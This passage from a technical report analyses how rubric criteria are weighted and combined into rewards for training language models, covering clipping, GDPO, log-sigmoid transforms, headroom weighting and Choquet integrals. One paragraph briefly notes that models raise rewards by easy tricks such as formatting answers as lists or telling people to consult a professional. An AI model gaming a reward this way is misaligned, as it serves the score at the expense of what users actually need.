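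A detail of the procedure may also have contributed to the fall. If all the responses in a group satisfied a criterion, or none did, its gain was undefined and it kept its raw score. Such a criterion can't help to rank the group, but its noise stayed on the original scale while the signal from the other criteria shrank to 1. At least one criterion kept its raw score in 114 of the 417 PointRubric groups and in 444 of the 565 RubricHub-6 groups. Equalising reduced accuracy only about a third to a half as much when the scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, a range that makes the mismatch of scales much smaller.

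### Clipping extreme scores

Leaving the gains unequal can also lead to wrong rankings. If one response satisfies two criteria with gains of 4 each, and another satisfies only a different criterion with a gain of 20, the second usually scores higher although it satisfies fewer criteria. In the PointRubric data, Mistral-7B's raw scores correctly ordered 99.0% of pairs when the unequal gains favoured the better response and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one.

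Fan and colleagues propose a compromise called Dual-Center Clipping. It pools the scores on all criteria for all responses in a group, then splits them into a low and a high cluster so that the scores lie as close as possible to their own cluster's median. It raises any score below the lower median to that median, reduces any score above the upper median to that median, and leaves the rest unchanged. It then takes the weighted average of the clipped scores.

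For example, suppose a group has two responses, and the first really satisfies criteria 2 and 3 while the second satisfies only criterion 1.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Raw total | Clipped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | −8 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| Second response | 14 | −3 | −3 | 8 | −3 |

The medians of the two clusters are −3 and 3. Clipping reduces the second response's advantage on criterion 1 from 22 points to 6, and the first response wins. Unlike equalising, clipping never magnifies a difference, so it doesn't amplify noise.

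Clipping improved ranking modestly. With equal weights, it raised the share of perfectly ranked groups on PointRubric from 75.30% to 77.22% for Mistral-7B, a gain of eight groups, and from 84.89% to 85.37% for Qwen3.6-27B. The largest gain was on RubricHub-6 with Qwen3.6-27B, from 36.99% to 42.12%. On a separate test portion of PointRubric, clipping helped Mistral-7B but did slightly worse than raw scores for Qwen3.6-27B. Clipping only from above produced 1,004 perfectly ranked groups overall, compared with 1,007 for clipping at both ends, so most of the benefit seems to come from limiting very high scores.

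The same test portion has official weights of 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. Fan and colleagues ranked the responses by their true totals under these weights, then checked whether applying the same weights to each judge's scores reproduced that ranking better than equal weights did. Across two judges and five ways of combining scores, the official weights did better in four cases, worse in four and the same in two. Most of the differences were small, and the correct weights had surprisingly little benefit.

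The effect was larger in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with GRPO, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The average score on WritingBench, a test of writing, was 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped scores. Better ranking may not be the only reason, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so one extreme score can shrink the differences among the other responses.

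### Normalising a summed reward

This division also discards information. *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a group of two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If the responses have totals of 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation, whereas the formula used earlier in this report would give −1 and +1.) Totals of 0 and 2, or of 1 and 2, give the same advantages. Satisfying two more criteria than the other response therefore produces no stronger an update than satisfying one more.

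Their alternative, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them. Totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41. GDPO then normalises the sums across the training batch, which keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. Any weights multiply the normalised rewards, so a reward no longer dominates just because it varies more. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, gives this as its reason for using GDPO.

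GDPO can still fail to distinguish between responses that earn different rewards. In another example from Liu and colleagues, two of three responses earn only the first reward and the other earns only the second, so all the totals are 1. With equal weights, GDPO still gives every response an advantage of zero, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here.

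Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on calling software tools, where one reward was for correct calls, on a scale from −3 to 3, and the other was 0 or 1 for correct format. These are the averages over five runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
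| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model failed to learn the format at all. The format reward may have been too small relative to the correctness reward, which had six times its range.

They also trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. For the smallest model, accuracy on the AIME competition problems was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and GDPO also produced fewer overlong answers. The model scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO's advantage was shortening answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

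GDPO has its own weakness, similar to the problem with the three cars, because it divides each reward by its spread within the group. If a group's accuracy ratings run only from 0.90 to 0.92, GDPO gives them the same spread as clarity ratings that run from 0.2 to 0.9. For a yes-or-no criterion in a group of 16, the gap between meeting and missing it is 2 if half the responses meet it and about 4.1 if all but one do. The trade-off between two criteria therefore changes from group to group, even though the written weights are fixed. That may be acceptable when the original scales are arbitrary, but it is harder to justify when someone chose the weights to set that trade-off deliberately.

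Normalising does not make the weights reliable controls either. In the maths experiment, with a model of 7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and rose clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25. They argue that keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, so the model learns to keep them short first at almost any weight. Once nearly every answer is short enough, the length reward hardly varies, so changing its weight has little effect.

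## Diminishing returns within and across criteria

When a reward for short answers stops affecting training, AI researchers often call this diminishing returns, although readers value short answers as much as before. The term also covers two different facts about value. More success on one criterion can be worth less and less, as when a tenth source for a claim adds little to the first nine. Success on one criterion can also make success on another less valuable, as when a second warning adds little for a patient who has already taken the first seriously. Applying a curve to the score for sources lets a weighted sum account for their falling value, but such curves can't account for the second warning, whose value depends on success on another criterion. The fading reward for short answers may not need any correction.

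### Falling value within one criterion

A weighted sum gives the tenth source as many points as the first. An additive value function can give it fewer, because each function v can be a curve. If n sources are worth 3√n points, the first adds 3 points and the tenth about 0.5. A curve whose slope keeps falling like this is called concave. The score is still a sum of separate terms, so it still requires preferential independence.

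A single yes-or-no criterion has only two levels, so it can't show diminishing returns. A rubric writer can approximate the curve with several criteria. For 3√n, where n is the number of sources cited, "cites at least one source", "cites at least four" and "cites at least nine" would earn 3 points each. As with prerequisites, this isn't double counting, because each weight covers only the added value.

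Returns can also increase. Thierry, the student choosing a sports car, valued a late gain of 0.2 seconds as much as an earlier gain of 0.3, so each tenth of a second was worth more to him as the car got faster. A concave score for acceleration would have misrepresented his preferences.

### Falling contributions across criteria

Let f(S) be the value of a response that has the set of features S. The function f is submodular if, for every set S contained in a larger set T, and every feature a outside T,

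f(S with a) − f(S) ≥ f(T with a) − f(T)

In other words, a feature never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it.

Suppose a patient describes chest pain. Telling the patient to go to hospital now is worth 5 points on its own, and saying that the pain could be a heart attack is worth 4. Together they are worth only 6, because either one is usually enough to make the patient go. Mentioning the heart attack therefore adds 4 points to a response that does neither, but only 1 point to a response that already tells the patient to go.

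No sum of separate terms gives these values, because if a response with neither feature is worth 0, terms of 5 and 4 must add up to 9. Applying a curve to each term doesn't help, because each feature is either present or absent. A sum still ranks these four responses correctly, and the ranking fails only when another criterion is added. Suppose asking about the patient's medication is worth 2 points, whatever else the response contains.

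| Features in the response | Value | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and heart attack | 6 | 9 |
| Instruction and medication question | 7 | 7 |
| Heart attack only | 4 | 4 |
| Medication question only | 2 | 2 |

A model that can include only two features would score higher with the less valuable pair. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the medication question would need more weight than the heart attack when the instruction is present and less when it is absent.

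One repair is to subtract 3 points when a response both gives the instruction and mentions the heart attack, which applies the inclusion-exclusion formula again (the next section covers measures of such interactions). Another is to add up the criteria that serve the same end and cap the subtotal. A cap of 6 on these two criteria gives the correct scores of 5 for the instruction alone, 4 for the heart attack alone and 6 for both. It doesn't affect the credit for the medication question, which a cap on the whole score would reduce.

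### What a curve changes under optimisation

Ignoring diminishing returns often does little harm when someone is choosing from a short list of similar options. It does more harm in optimisation, which can keep raising whatever adds the most to the score at the margin.

Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between accuracy (x) and clarity (y). If the score is 3x + 2y, every unit earns more on accuracy, so all 10 go there. The same would happen with weights of 2.01 and 2. If the score is 3√x + 2√y, the best split makes the last bit of effort equally productive on both criteria:

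3 ÷ (2√x) = 2 ÷ (2√y)

This gives x = 2.25y, or about 6.9 units for accuracy and 3.1 for clarity.

| Accuracy, clarity | 3x + 2y | 3√x + 2√y |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 30.0 | 9.5 |
| 6.9, 3.1 | 26.9 | 11.4 |
| 5, 5 | 25.0 | 11.2 |

Wrong weights also do less harm with the curved score. If the weights should have been 2 and 3 instead of 3 and 2, the split of 6.9 and 3.1 still gives 92% of the best possible value. With the straight score, putting everything into accuracy gives only two thirds.

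The same split can arise for another reason. Suppose the value is three times the accuracy rating plus twice the clarity rating, but each rating rises only with the square root of effort. Maximising the plain weighted sum then gives 6.9 and 3.1 without any change to the score. If the developer also takes the square root of each rating in the score, the split moves to about 6.3 and 3.7, which puts too much effort into clarity. So before building diminishing returns into a score, a developer needs to know whether further clarity is worth less or is only harder to achieve.

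### Log-sigmoid rewards

Reward models are a natural place to apply a curve with diminishing returns. Most of them follow the Bradley–Terry model, where the probability that people prefer one response to another is σ(difference in rewards), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Rewards have no upper limit because they are on a log-odds scale.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two responses, one that beats a reference response 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses. Yet their rewards differ by about 2.3, and training on the raw rewards can multiply the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's by 10.

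Their remedy starts from what training aims at. With a penalty of strength γ for moving away from the original model, the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(u/γ)

where u is the reward used in training. Wang and colleagues would like it to be proportional to

original probability × (chance that the response is good)^(1/γ)

The two expressions match if u is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good. If "good" means better than a reference response with reward r_ref, then

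u = log σ(r − r_ref)

u rises as fast as r when r is well below r_ref, and flattens out towards 0 when r is above it. The slope is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), which is the chance that the reference is better. It is 0.5 for a response as good as the reference and 0.01 for one that beats the reference 99% of the time. In the example, the factor of 10 falls to 1.01.

Wang and colleagues combine several criteria by adding the transformed rewards. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the total is the logarithm of the chance that the response is good on every criterion, provided that the judgements are independent for a given response. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two criteria, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The sums of their raw rewards are equal, but the sum of transformed rewards is higher for the balanced response. Its chance of being good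 on both criteria is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, about 1.8 times the other's chance of 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45.

This is still a sum of separate curves, so it accounts for diminishing returns within each criterion but not for how meeting one criterion can reduce the value of meeting another. For the patient with chest pain, one of the two warnings is nearly enough, and a reward that requires both would set the wrong target.

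In their main experiment, they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. The transformed sum produced more responses that improved on both qualities than the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards, whatever the strength of the penalty. When they trained for one quality at a time, the transformation also made the model less likely to format answers as lists or tell people to consult a professional, which are both easy ways to raise rewards.

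Some of the improvement comes from reducing the effect of noise, which is unrelated to value. A reward model can't reliably tell an excellent response from a slightly better one, so flattening the top of the scale keeps training from optimizing for differences that are mostly noise. Another comparison reduced this effect by picking the best of up to 191 responses without any training. The transformed sum still did better, which suggests that the way it combines the criteria helps too.

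The position of the curve matters as much as its shape. A log-sigmoid with the same reference value for every prompt did worse than the raw reward. Bradley–Terry rewards are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, so a fixed reference may be far too low for one prompt and unreachably high for another. When training for helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues set the reference for each prompt to an estimate of the 85th percentile of rewards for the original model's responses. When they combined rewards, the reference values also served as weights. A lower reference for harmlessness makes that reward flatten sooner, so training focuses more on helpfulness.

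*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) takes another approach, with a curve that draws on the Inada conditions from economics. Under these conditions, the first small gain is worth a great deal and further gains are eventually worth almost nothing. The paper compares this with a linear sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. A rubric with graded ratings can use the same idea by giving little extra credit above a chosen rating.

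### Criteria that every response meets

A criterion can stop providing a training signal even if meeting it is still just as valuable. If every response in a group meets the criterion, its points raise all the rewards equally and cancel out of GRPO's advantages, whatever its weight. A criterion that no response meets also has no effect on the advantages.

Responses in a group often all get the same result on a criterion. *RuACT* (2026) reports 122,768 observations of a query paired with one of its criteria, collected while Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions. Every response in the group met the criterion in 35.69% of the observations (saturated), and none did in 25.19% (unreachable). Only the remaining observations, about 39%, could affect the update.

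Responses can still differ in quality on a saturated criterion. For example, they may all mention side effects, while some explain them much better. When a separate judge gave graded scores on saturated criteria, the scores differed in 71% of cases. *RuACT* therefore uses a language model to break a saturated criterion into narrower ones. It keeps up to three that separate the current responses and gives them half the original criterion's weight. This split leaves the topic's total weight unchanged.

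However, it assumes that the finer distinctions deserve half the weight. Half is too much if mentioning side effects at all provides most of the value. For a saturated criterion, only the finer distinctions affect training.

Unreachable criteria need a different remedy. In a test on 100 of them, Qwen3-4B met the criterion 1.13% of the time with a normal prompt and 91.25% of the time when the prompt included the criterion as a hint. The model could already meet these criteria but rarely did so without the hint. *RuACT* trains the model to respond to the normal prompt more as it does to the hinted one, but only when the hinted response gets a higher total reward than all the ordinary responses.

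Across four medical and scientific benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 56.5% after ordinary GRPO, 57.3% after GRPO with weights adjusted to favour informative criteria, and 59.1% after training with both remedies. The smaller gain from adjusting the weights alone is expected given the cancellation, since changing the weights can't restore a signal missing from the whole group.

### Focal Reward

Other methods do change the weights, and move them from nearly saturated criteria to those with more headroom, meaning room for improvement. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, give this formula for criterion k:

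new weight ∝ wk·(1 − Pk + ε)^γ

Here Pk is the criterion's saturation, ε is a small constant, and γ, set to 2 in the main experiments, controls how strongly the weight shifts. The method then rescales the weights to keep their total the same. A judge rates each response from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and Pk is the average rating divided by 10. Responses with high rewards count more in this average, because weak responses fail many criteria that the model's better responses already meet.

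The shift can be large. For three criteria with equal weights of 1 and saturations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the new weights are 0.06, 0.22 and 2.72 if ε is negligible. The third criterion, which has the most headroom, now has 91% of the total weight and 49 times the weight of the first, which is the most saturated.

Huang and colleagues trained three models and tested them on six benchmarks. These are the average scores:

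| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.82 | 49.98 | 54.42 |
| Veto | 40.19 | 53.70 | 61.38 |
| Minimum score | 40.59 | 53.96 | 61.30 |
| Sum, uniform weights | 43.49 | 58.01 | 65.47 |
| Sum, model-assigned weights | 43.25 | 58.64 | 66.36 |
| Focal Reward, from uniform weights | 45.68 | 60.02 | 67.91 |
| Focal Reward, from model-assigned weights | 45.25 | 59.96 | 68.86 |

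On the three models, the better version of Focal Reward beat the better fixed sum by averages of 2.19, 1.38 and 2.50 points. The version that starts from model-assigned weights won all 18 model-benchmark comparisons. The version that starts from uniform weights won 17 and lost one, by 59.83 to 60.23. Much of the 2.50-point gain comes from an 8.5-point lead on Arena-Hard. On the other five benchmarks, that model gained about 1.3 points on average.

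The veto and minimum-score rules scored below both plain sums in all 18 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, the largest model did worse with either rule than with no training. A rule based only on the lowest rating ignores every other difference between responses, which may leave too little to learn from. However, the experiment tested only one version of each rule.

In one of their examples, the prompt required first-person role play. The fixed sum gave a high reward to a fluent, detailed response that wasn't in the first person, because it did well on the many general criteria. With headroom weighting, Focal Reward gave more weight to the neglected requirement and favoured a response that met it.

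The ratings on individual criteria fit this account. Huang and colleagues sorted the criteria by how well the untrained models did on them. On hard criteria, the share of responses that passed was 5 to 10 percentage points higher with Focal Reward than with a fixed sum. On easy criteria, the two methods differed by at most 0.8 points. Responses were also 17% to 32% shorter with Focal Reward.

Their theoretical argument is weaker. It uses the earlier formula for the best weights, Σ⁻¹μ, but redefines the edge μi as how much criterion i favours the choice that helps learning most. They assume that the noise is independent and equal across criteria, and that each μi is proportional to wi times a power of the criterion's headroom. Their weighting formula follows directly from these assumptions, so it depends on useful signal growing with headroom. That assumption fails for unreachable criteria,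 which have the most headroom but provide no signal.

### SA-MRPO

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, apply a similar discount to GDPO, the method that normalises each reward before adding them. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each normalised reward by

wk·(1 − sk)^γ

where sk is the average reward over the whole training batch, on a scale from its lowest to its highest possible value. With γ = 0, it is the same as GDPO.

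On mathematics problems, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was on the AIME competition problems, where a model with 7 billion parameters scored 16.5% with SA-MRPO and 11.5% with GDPO. SA-MRPO also exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of the 15 comparisons, although never in more than 1.7% of its answers. Each of these results comes from one training run. In programming, SA-MRPO passed more tests than GDPO on three benchmarks and fewer on a fourth.

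Another experiment repeated the training with different random seeds. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, received one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. The reward for short answers gave full credit up to 1,024 tokens and none at 2,048 or more. The SAW method weights rewards by how much they vary.

| Training | Correctness reward | Length reward | Sum of the two | Accuracy on four benchmarks | Average tokens |
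|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.419 | 0.746 | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 1.445 | 42.6% | 487 |
| Focal Reward, adapted | 0.474 | 0.989 | 1.463 | 45.3% | 574 |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 | 1.437 | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 | 1.456 | 49.9% | 856 |

GDPO made the answers very short and lowered benchmark accuracy by about 5 points. SA-MRPO was the only method in the table that improved on the untrained model's accuracy, and it made answers about 60% shorter. Its lead over SAW is uncertain, because each method's accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs and SA-MRPO had only two runs on these benchmarks.

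A faulty checker can make a criterion appear to have more room for improvement than it does, for example by giving short answers no credit for length. One test with a smaller model set the length reward to zero for about 30% of answers. SA-MRPO lost 2.1 points of correctness and GDPO lost 5.9, so the discount didn't make the damage worse in this test, though each figure again comes from a single run.

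### Value or speed of learning

Headroom weights might correct a mistake about what is valuable, or they might only help a model learn faster. Taken as a claim about value, they are hard to defend. Suppose a share s of responses meets a criterion. Leaving normalisation aside, multiplying its weight by (1 − s)^γ has the same effect as giving s the value

V(s) = −w·(1 − s)^(γ+1) ÷ (γ + 1)

because the slope of V is w·(1 − s)^γ. With γ = 1, raising s from 0.5 to 0.6 is then worth nine times as much as raising it from 0.9 to 1. But each response goes to one person, and a patient who gets the wrong dose is no better off because 98% of other patients got the right one. Ten more correct doses in every hundred are worth the same in both cases.

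The log-sigmoid reward avoids this problem because its slope depends on how good the individual response is. A response far below the reference gets the full penalty however well the others do, whereas with headroom weights, the penalty shrinks as the others improve.

The case for using headroom weights to speed up learning is much stronger. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the human-chosen weights for evaluation but direct training towards criteria that the current model can learn from. They argue that a sum with fixed weights conflates a criterion's importance with its current usefulness for training. Keeping the two separate also suggests a test. If headroom weights only improve learning, the trained model should do better even when scored with the original weights.

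Focal Reward passes this test by a small margin. Averaged over all criteria, its ratings were 0.01 to 0.04 points out of 10 higher than those from the fixed sum in all six combinations of model and subject. Another result supports the same conclusion. When Huang and colleagues calculated the headroom weights once and then kept them fixed, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.0 on the four general benchmarks, about the same as with uniform weights (46.1). With weights that kept adapting, it averaged 48.6. If the original weights had simply been too low for the hard criteria, the frozen weights should have helped too.

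In the SA-MRPO comparison, the rewards for correctness and short length conflict, since longer reasoning often leads to more correct answers. If the two count equally, GDPO scored 1.445 in total and SA-MRPO scored between 1.439 and 1.462, depending on γ, so SA-MRPO made little difference to the total. It did change the balance between the two, giving more correct answers but earning less credit for short ones. Most people would probably prefer that balance, but if so, equal weights were the wrong choice. The comparison lacks a useful control, GDPO with a larger fixed weight on correctness.

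Changing the compromise is riskier when the nearly saturated criterion concerns safety. Suppose 99% of responses avoid recommending a dangerous dose, while half meet an equally weighted criterion for completeness. In a group of 16 with one dangerous response, GDPO scores that response 4.1 units below the others on safety. In a group where half the responses are complete, it scores the incomplete ones 2 units below the rest on completeness. With γ = 0.75, SA-MRPO reduces these gaps to 0.13 and 1.19. The weight on safety recovers as dangerous responses become more common, but only to 18% of its original value by the time one response in ten is dangerous. Developers could exempt safety criteria from the discount, but they would have to choose which ones by hand, because saturation doesn't measure how serious the remaining failures are.

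## Criteria whose value depends on one another

Headroom weights change how much a criterion counts as a model improves. A criterion's worth can also depend on what else the same response contains, as the worth of the right dose depends on the drug. If a response that meets neither of two criteria is worth 0, their interaction is

interaction = value of both − value of the first alone − value of the second alone

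Two criteria are substitutes if meeting both is worth less than the sum of their separate values, and complements if it is worth more. Their interaction is the difference, which is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. Adding the separate values gives the right total only when the interaction is zero.

| Two criteria | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
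| "Go to hospital now" and "this could be a heart attack" | 5 | 4 | 6 | −3 |
| "Well written" and "easy to follow" | 3 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| "Go to hospital now" and a question about medication | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Right drug and right dose | 2 | 0 | 10 | +8 |

(The drug and dose figures are illustrative. The others come from earlier examples.)

Some criteria are substitutes because they overlap. "Well written" and "easy to follow" both give credit for short sentences, which are worth 1 point, so the interaction between the two criteria is −1. Criteria that don't overlap can also be substitutes. The instruction to go to hospital and the warning about a heart attack give the patient different information, and the warning adds little to the instruction only because both serve the same purpose. Listing separate features removes overlap, but it wouldn't help here because the instruction and the warning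 are already separate features.

### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. He called the exceptions organic unities. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, points out that a knife and fork are much more useful together than either is alone, and that tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish.

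The same assumption appears in a common form of moral argument. A philosopher tests whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels used this method in 1975 to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. In one of his cases, a man drowns his young cousin. In the other, a man sets out to do the same, finds the cousin already drowning and watches him die. Neither man seems morally worse, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die can't matter in euthanasia either.

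Shelly Kagan called this form of reasoning a contrast argument. In *The additive fallacy* (1988), he argued that it relies on an unstated assumption that a factor adds the same amount in every setting. Without that assumption, a comparison in one setting doesn't show what the factor is worth in others. Someone who tested the heart attack warning only in responses that already tell the patient to go to hospital would badly underestimate its value. Kagan's objection shows only that the drowning cases can't settle the matter for euthanasia, not that killing is worse than letting die.

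One reply is that the parts add up if we describe them properly. Brown discusses a view, inspired by Kant, that happiness is good when a virtuous person has it but bad when a vicious person does. The second column below contains Brown's illustrative values.

| Person | Value | Virtue | Getting what they deserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
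| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No fixed weight on happiness fits these values, because happiness adds 2 for a virtuous person and subtracts 2 for a vicious one. But Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that what matters in such cases is whether people get what they deserve. If we replace happiness with desert, weights of 4 and 2 reproduce all four values exactly. Schwarz regards additivity as a constraint on how we should describe our values, so if they don't add up, we have misidentified what we ultimately care about. Roger Crisp, quoted in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, similarly holds that moral theory should look for the properties that can safely be added. Rewriting a rubric so that one criterion covers both the drug and the dose follows the same strategy.

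Brown also replies that many counterexamples to additivity count something twice. Brown takes the parts of a statement to be the weaker statements it implies. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both imply "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts that shared part twice. Brown proves that suitable values for the parts always exist when the parts don't overlap. In this example, the parts are four statements that each rule out one row of the table. Ruling out the rows, from top to bottom, is worth −2, 0, 2 and 4. A virtuous and happy person makes the last three statements true, so the total is 0 + 2 + 4 = 6.

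Brown concludes that additivity is an empty requirement for parts like these. Nobody can make it true that a person is not both virtuous and happy without also making one of the other three combinations true (virtue alone, happiness alone, or neither), and only the values of complete combinations affect what we should do. Additivity does constrain the values of parts that can exist alone, but it is often implausible for them. For example, a painting may be good because its halves contrast, but neither half contains that contrast.

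Brown's method is little help to someone writing a rubric. With n yes-or-no criteria, it uses 2ⁿ parts, and the writer must already know the totals to calculate the value of each part. A rubric is useful because a few criteria let people score responses that nobody has valued yet. The writer therefore needs a short additive description, which Brown's proof doesn't guarantee.

### Keeney's multiplicative utility function

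If rewriting the criteria doesn't help, the score itself can include interactions. In 1974 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney derived a simple form, which assumes that a person's preferences between gambles on any group of criteria don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. This is weaker than additive independence, because it lets people care about which results occur together. The utility U then either is a weighted sum or satisfies

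1 + K·U = (1 + K·k1·u1)·(1 + K·k2·u2)· ... ·(1 + K·kn·un)

Each ui is the utility of one criterion's rating, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The constant ki is the overall utility when criterion i is at its best and all the others are at their worst. With two criteria, the equation reduces to

U = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + K·k1·k2·u1·u2

The interaction constant K follows from the other constants, because U must equal 1 when everything is at its best. For two criteria,

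K = (1 − k1 − k2) ÷ (k1·k2)

If a knife and a fork are each worth 0.25 alone and 1 together, K is 8. A positive K means the criteria are complements. For the hospital instruction and the heart attack warning, dividing the values by 6 gives k1 = 0.83 and k2 = 0.67, so K is −0.9. A negative K, which is never below −1, means the criteria are substitutes. When the constants add up to 1, K is 0 and the weighted sum is correct.

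In the coin-toss test for additive independence, a person prefers the matched toss if their K is positive and the mixed toss if it is negative.

Keeney's function needs only one more constant than a general set of weights, but this makes it rigid. A criterion that is worthless alone has ki = 0, so its factor is always 1 and it never affects the score. This means the function can't represent the drug and dose. Because all the criteria share one K, every pair must also interact in the same direction. A school that regards mathematics and physics as substitutes, but science and literature as complements, needs a more flexible score.

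### Grabisch's three students

In *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making*, Grabisch (1996) imagines a school that leans towards science and so gives mathematics, physics and literature weights of 3, 3 and 2. Marks run from 0 to 20.

| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 16 | 10 | 15.25 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 18 | 12.75 |
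| C | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14.63 |

For student A, the weighted mean is (3×18 + 3×16 + 2×10) ÷ 8 = 15.25. Student A comes first despite a poor mark in literature, but the school wants to favour students without weak subjects. Grabisch therefore gives a weight to every set of subjects as well as to each subject alone.

| Set of subjects | Set weight | Sum of the single weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.45 | 0.45 |
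| Physics | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Literature | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics and physics | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics and literature | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Physics and literature | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The weights of the individual subjects keep the ratio of 3:3:2. Mathematics and physics together get much less than the sum of their weights, which makes them substitutes. Literature paired with either science gets more than the sum of their weights, which makes them complements. The empty set has a weight of 0. Adding a subject to a set can never lower its weight, and *RIGA* (2023) notes that this rule keeps the score consistent with dominance, so a student who does at least as well as another in every subject never gets a lower score.

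The Choquet integral turns these set weights into a score. It sorts a student's marks from lowest to highest and climbs from one to the next, multiplying each step by the weight of the set of subjects whose marks reach at least that high:

score = sum of (this mark − next lower mark) × weight of the subjects at or above this mark

Student A has at least 10 in every subject, so the first 10 points get the full weight of 1. Only mathematics and physics reach 16, so the next 6 points get a weight of 0.5. Only mathematics reaches 18, so the last 2 points get a weight of 0.45.

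| Student | Calculation | Choquet score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10×1 + 6×0.50 + 2×0.45 | 13.9 |
| B | 10×1 + 2×0.90 + 6×0.30 | 13.6 |
| C | 14×1 + 1×0.90 | 14.9 |

Student C, whose marks are the most even, now comes first. But ordinary weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 give scores of 14.2, 13.8 and 14.7, which put the students in the same order, so this example doesn't show that the school needs a Choquet integral.

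Other students do show why set weights are needed. Suppose two students both have 18 in mathematics. The first has 16 in physics and 10 in literature, and the second has 10 in physics and 16 in literature. With Grabisch's set weights, the first scores 13.9 and the second 16.3, so the student who is better at literature ranks higher. If both had 8 in mathematics instead, the first would score 12.5 and the second 11.6, and the order would reverse. This reversal violates preferential independence, so no weighted sum can reproduce both rankings.

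Grabisch discounts mathematics and physics because students who are good at one are usually good at the other. *Identification of Choquet capacity in multicriteria sorting problems through stochastic inverse analysis* (2020) describes a dean who discounts good marks in both mathematics and statistics for the same reason. As with Thierry's cars, correlation alone doesn't justify the discount. The school's wish for balanced students is a better justification, because it is a preference about how the subjects combine.

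The Choquet integral also needs subjects to be marked on comparable scales, because it sorts each student's marks across subjects. Suppose the literature teacher had given A and C 5 more marks each. Both their weighted means would rise by 1.25, leaving the gap between them unchanged. But their Choquet scores would both become 16.4, so C would lose the lead even though both students received the same increase.

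The weights on sets of criteria are also the same at every level of achievement, which may not match people's preferences. In an example from *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019), a dean treats mathematics and physics as redundant for marks below 25 out of 30 but as complements above 25. The paper represents this with weights that change with the level of the marks, which requires choosing even more numbers.

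### Shapley values and interaction indices

A table of weights for sets of criteria doesn't make clear how important each criterion is overall. One measure of overall importance is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. According to Grabisch and Labreuche (2008), Toshiaki Murofushi proposed using it for criteria in 1992.

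A subject's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the set weight when the subjects are added one at a time in random order. Mathematics comes first in a third of the orders, where it adds 0.45, and last in another third, where it adds 0.10. In a sixth of the orders it comes second after physics and adds 0.05, and in the remaining sixth it comes second after literature and adds 0.60. The average is about 0.29. Physics has the same value by symmetry, and literature has 0.42.

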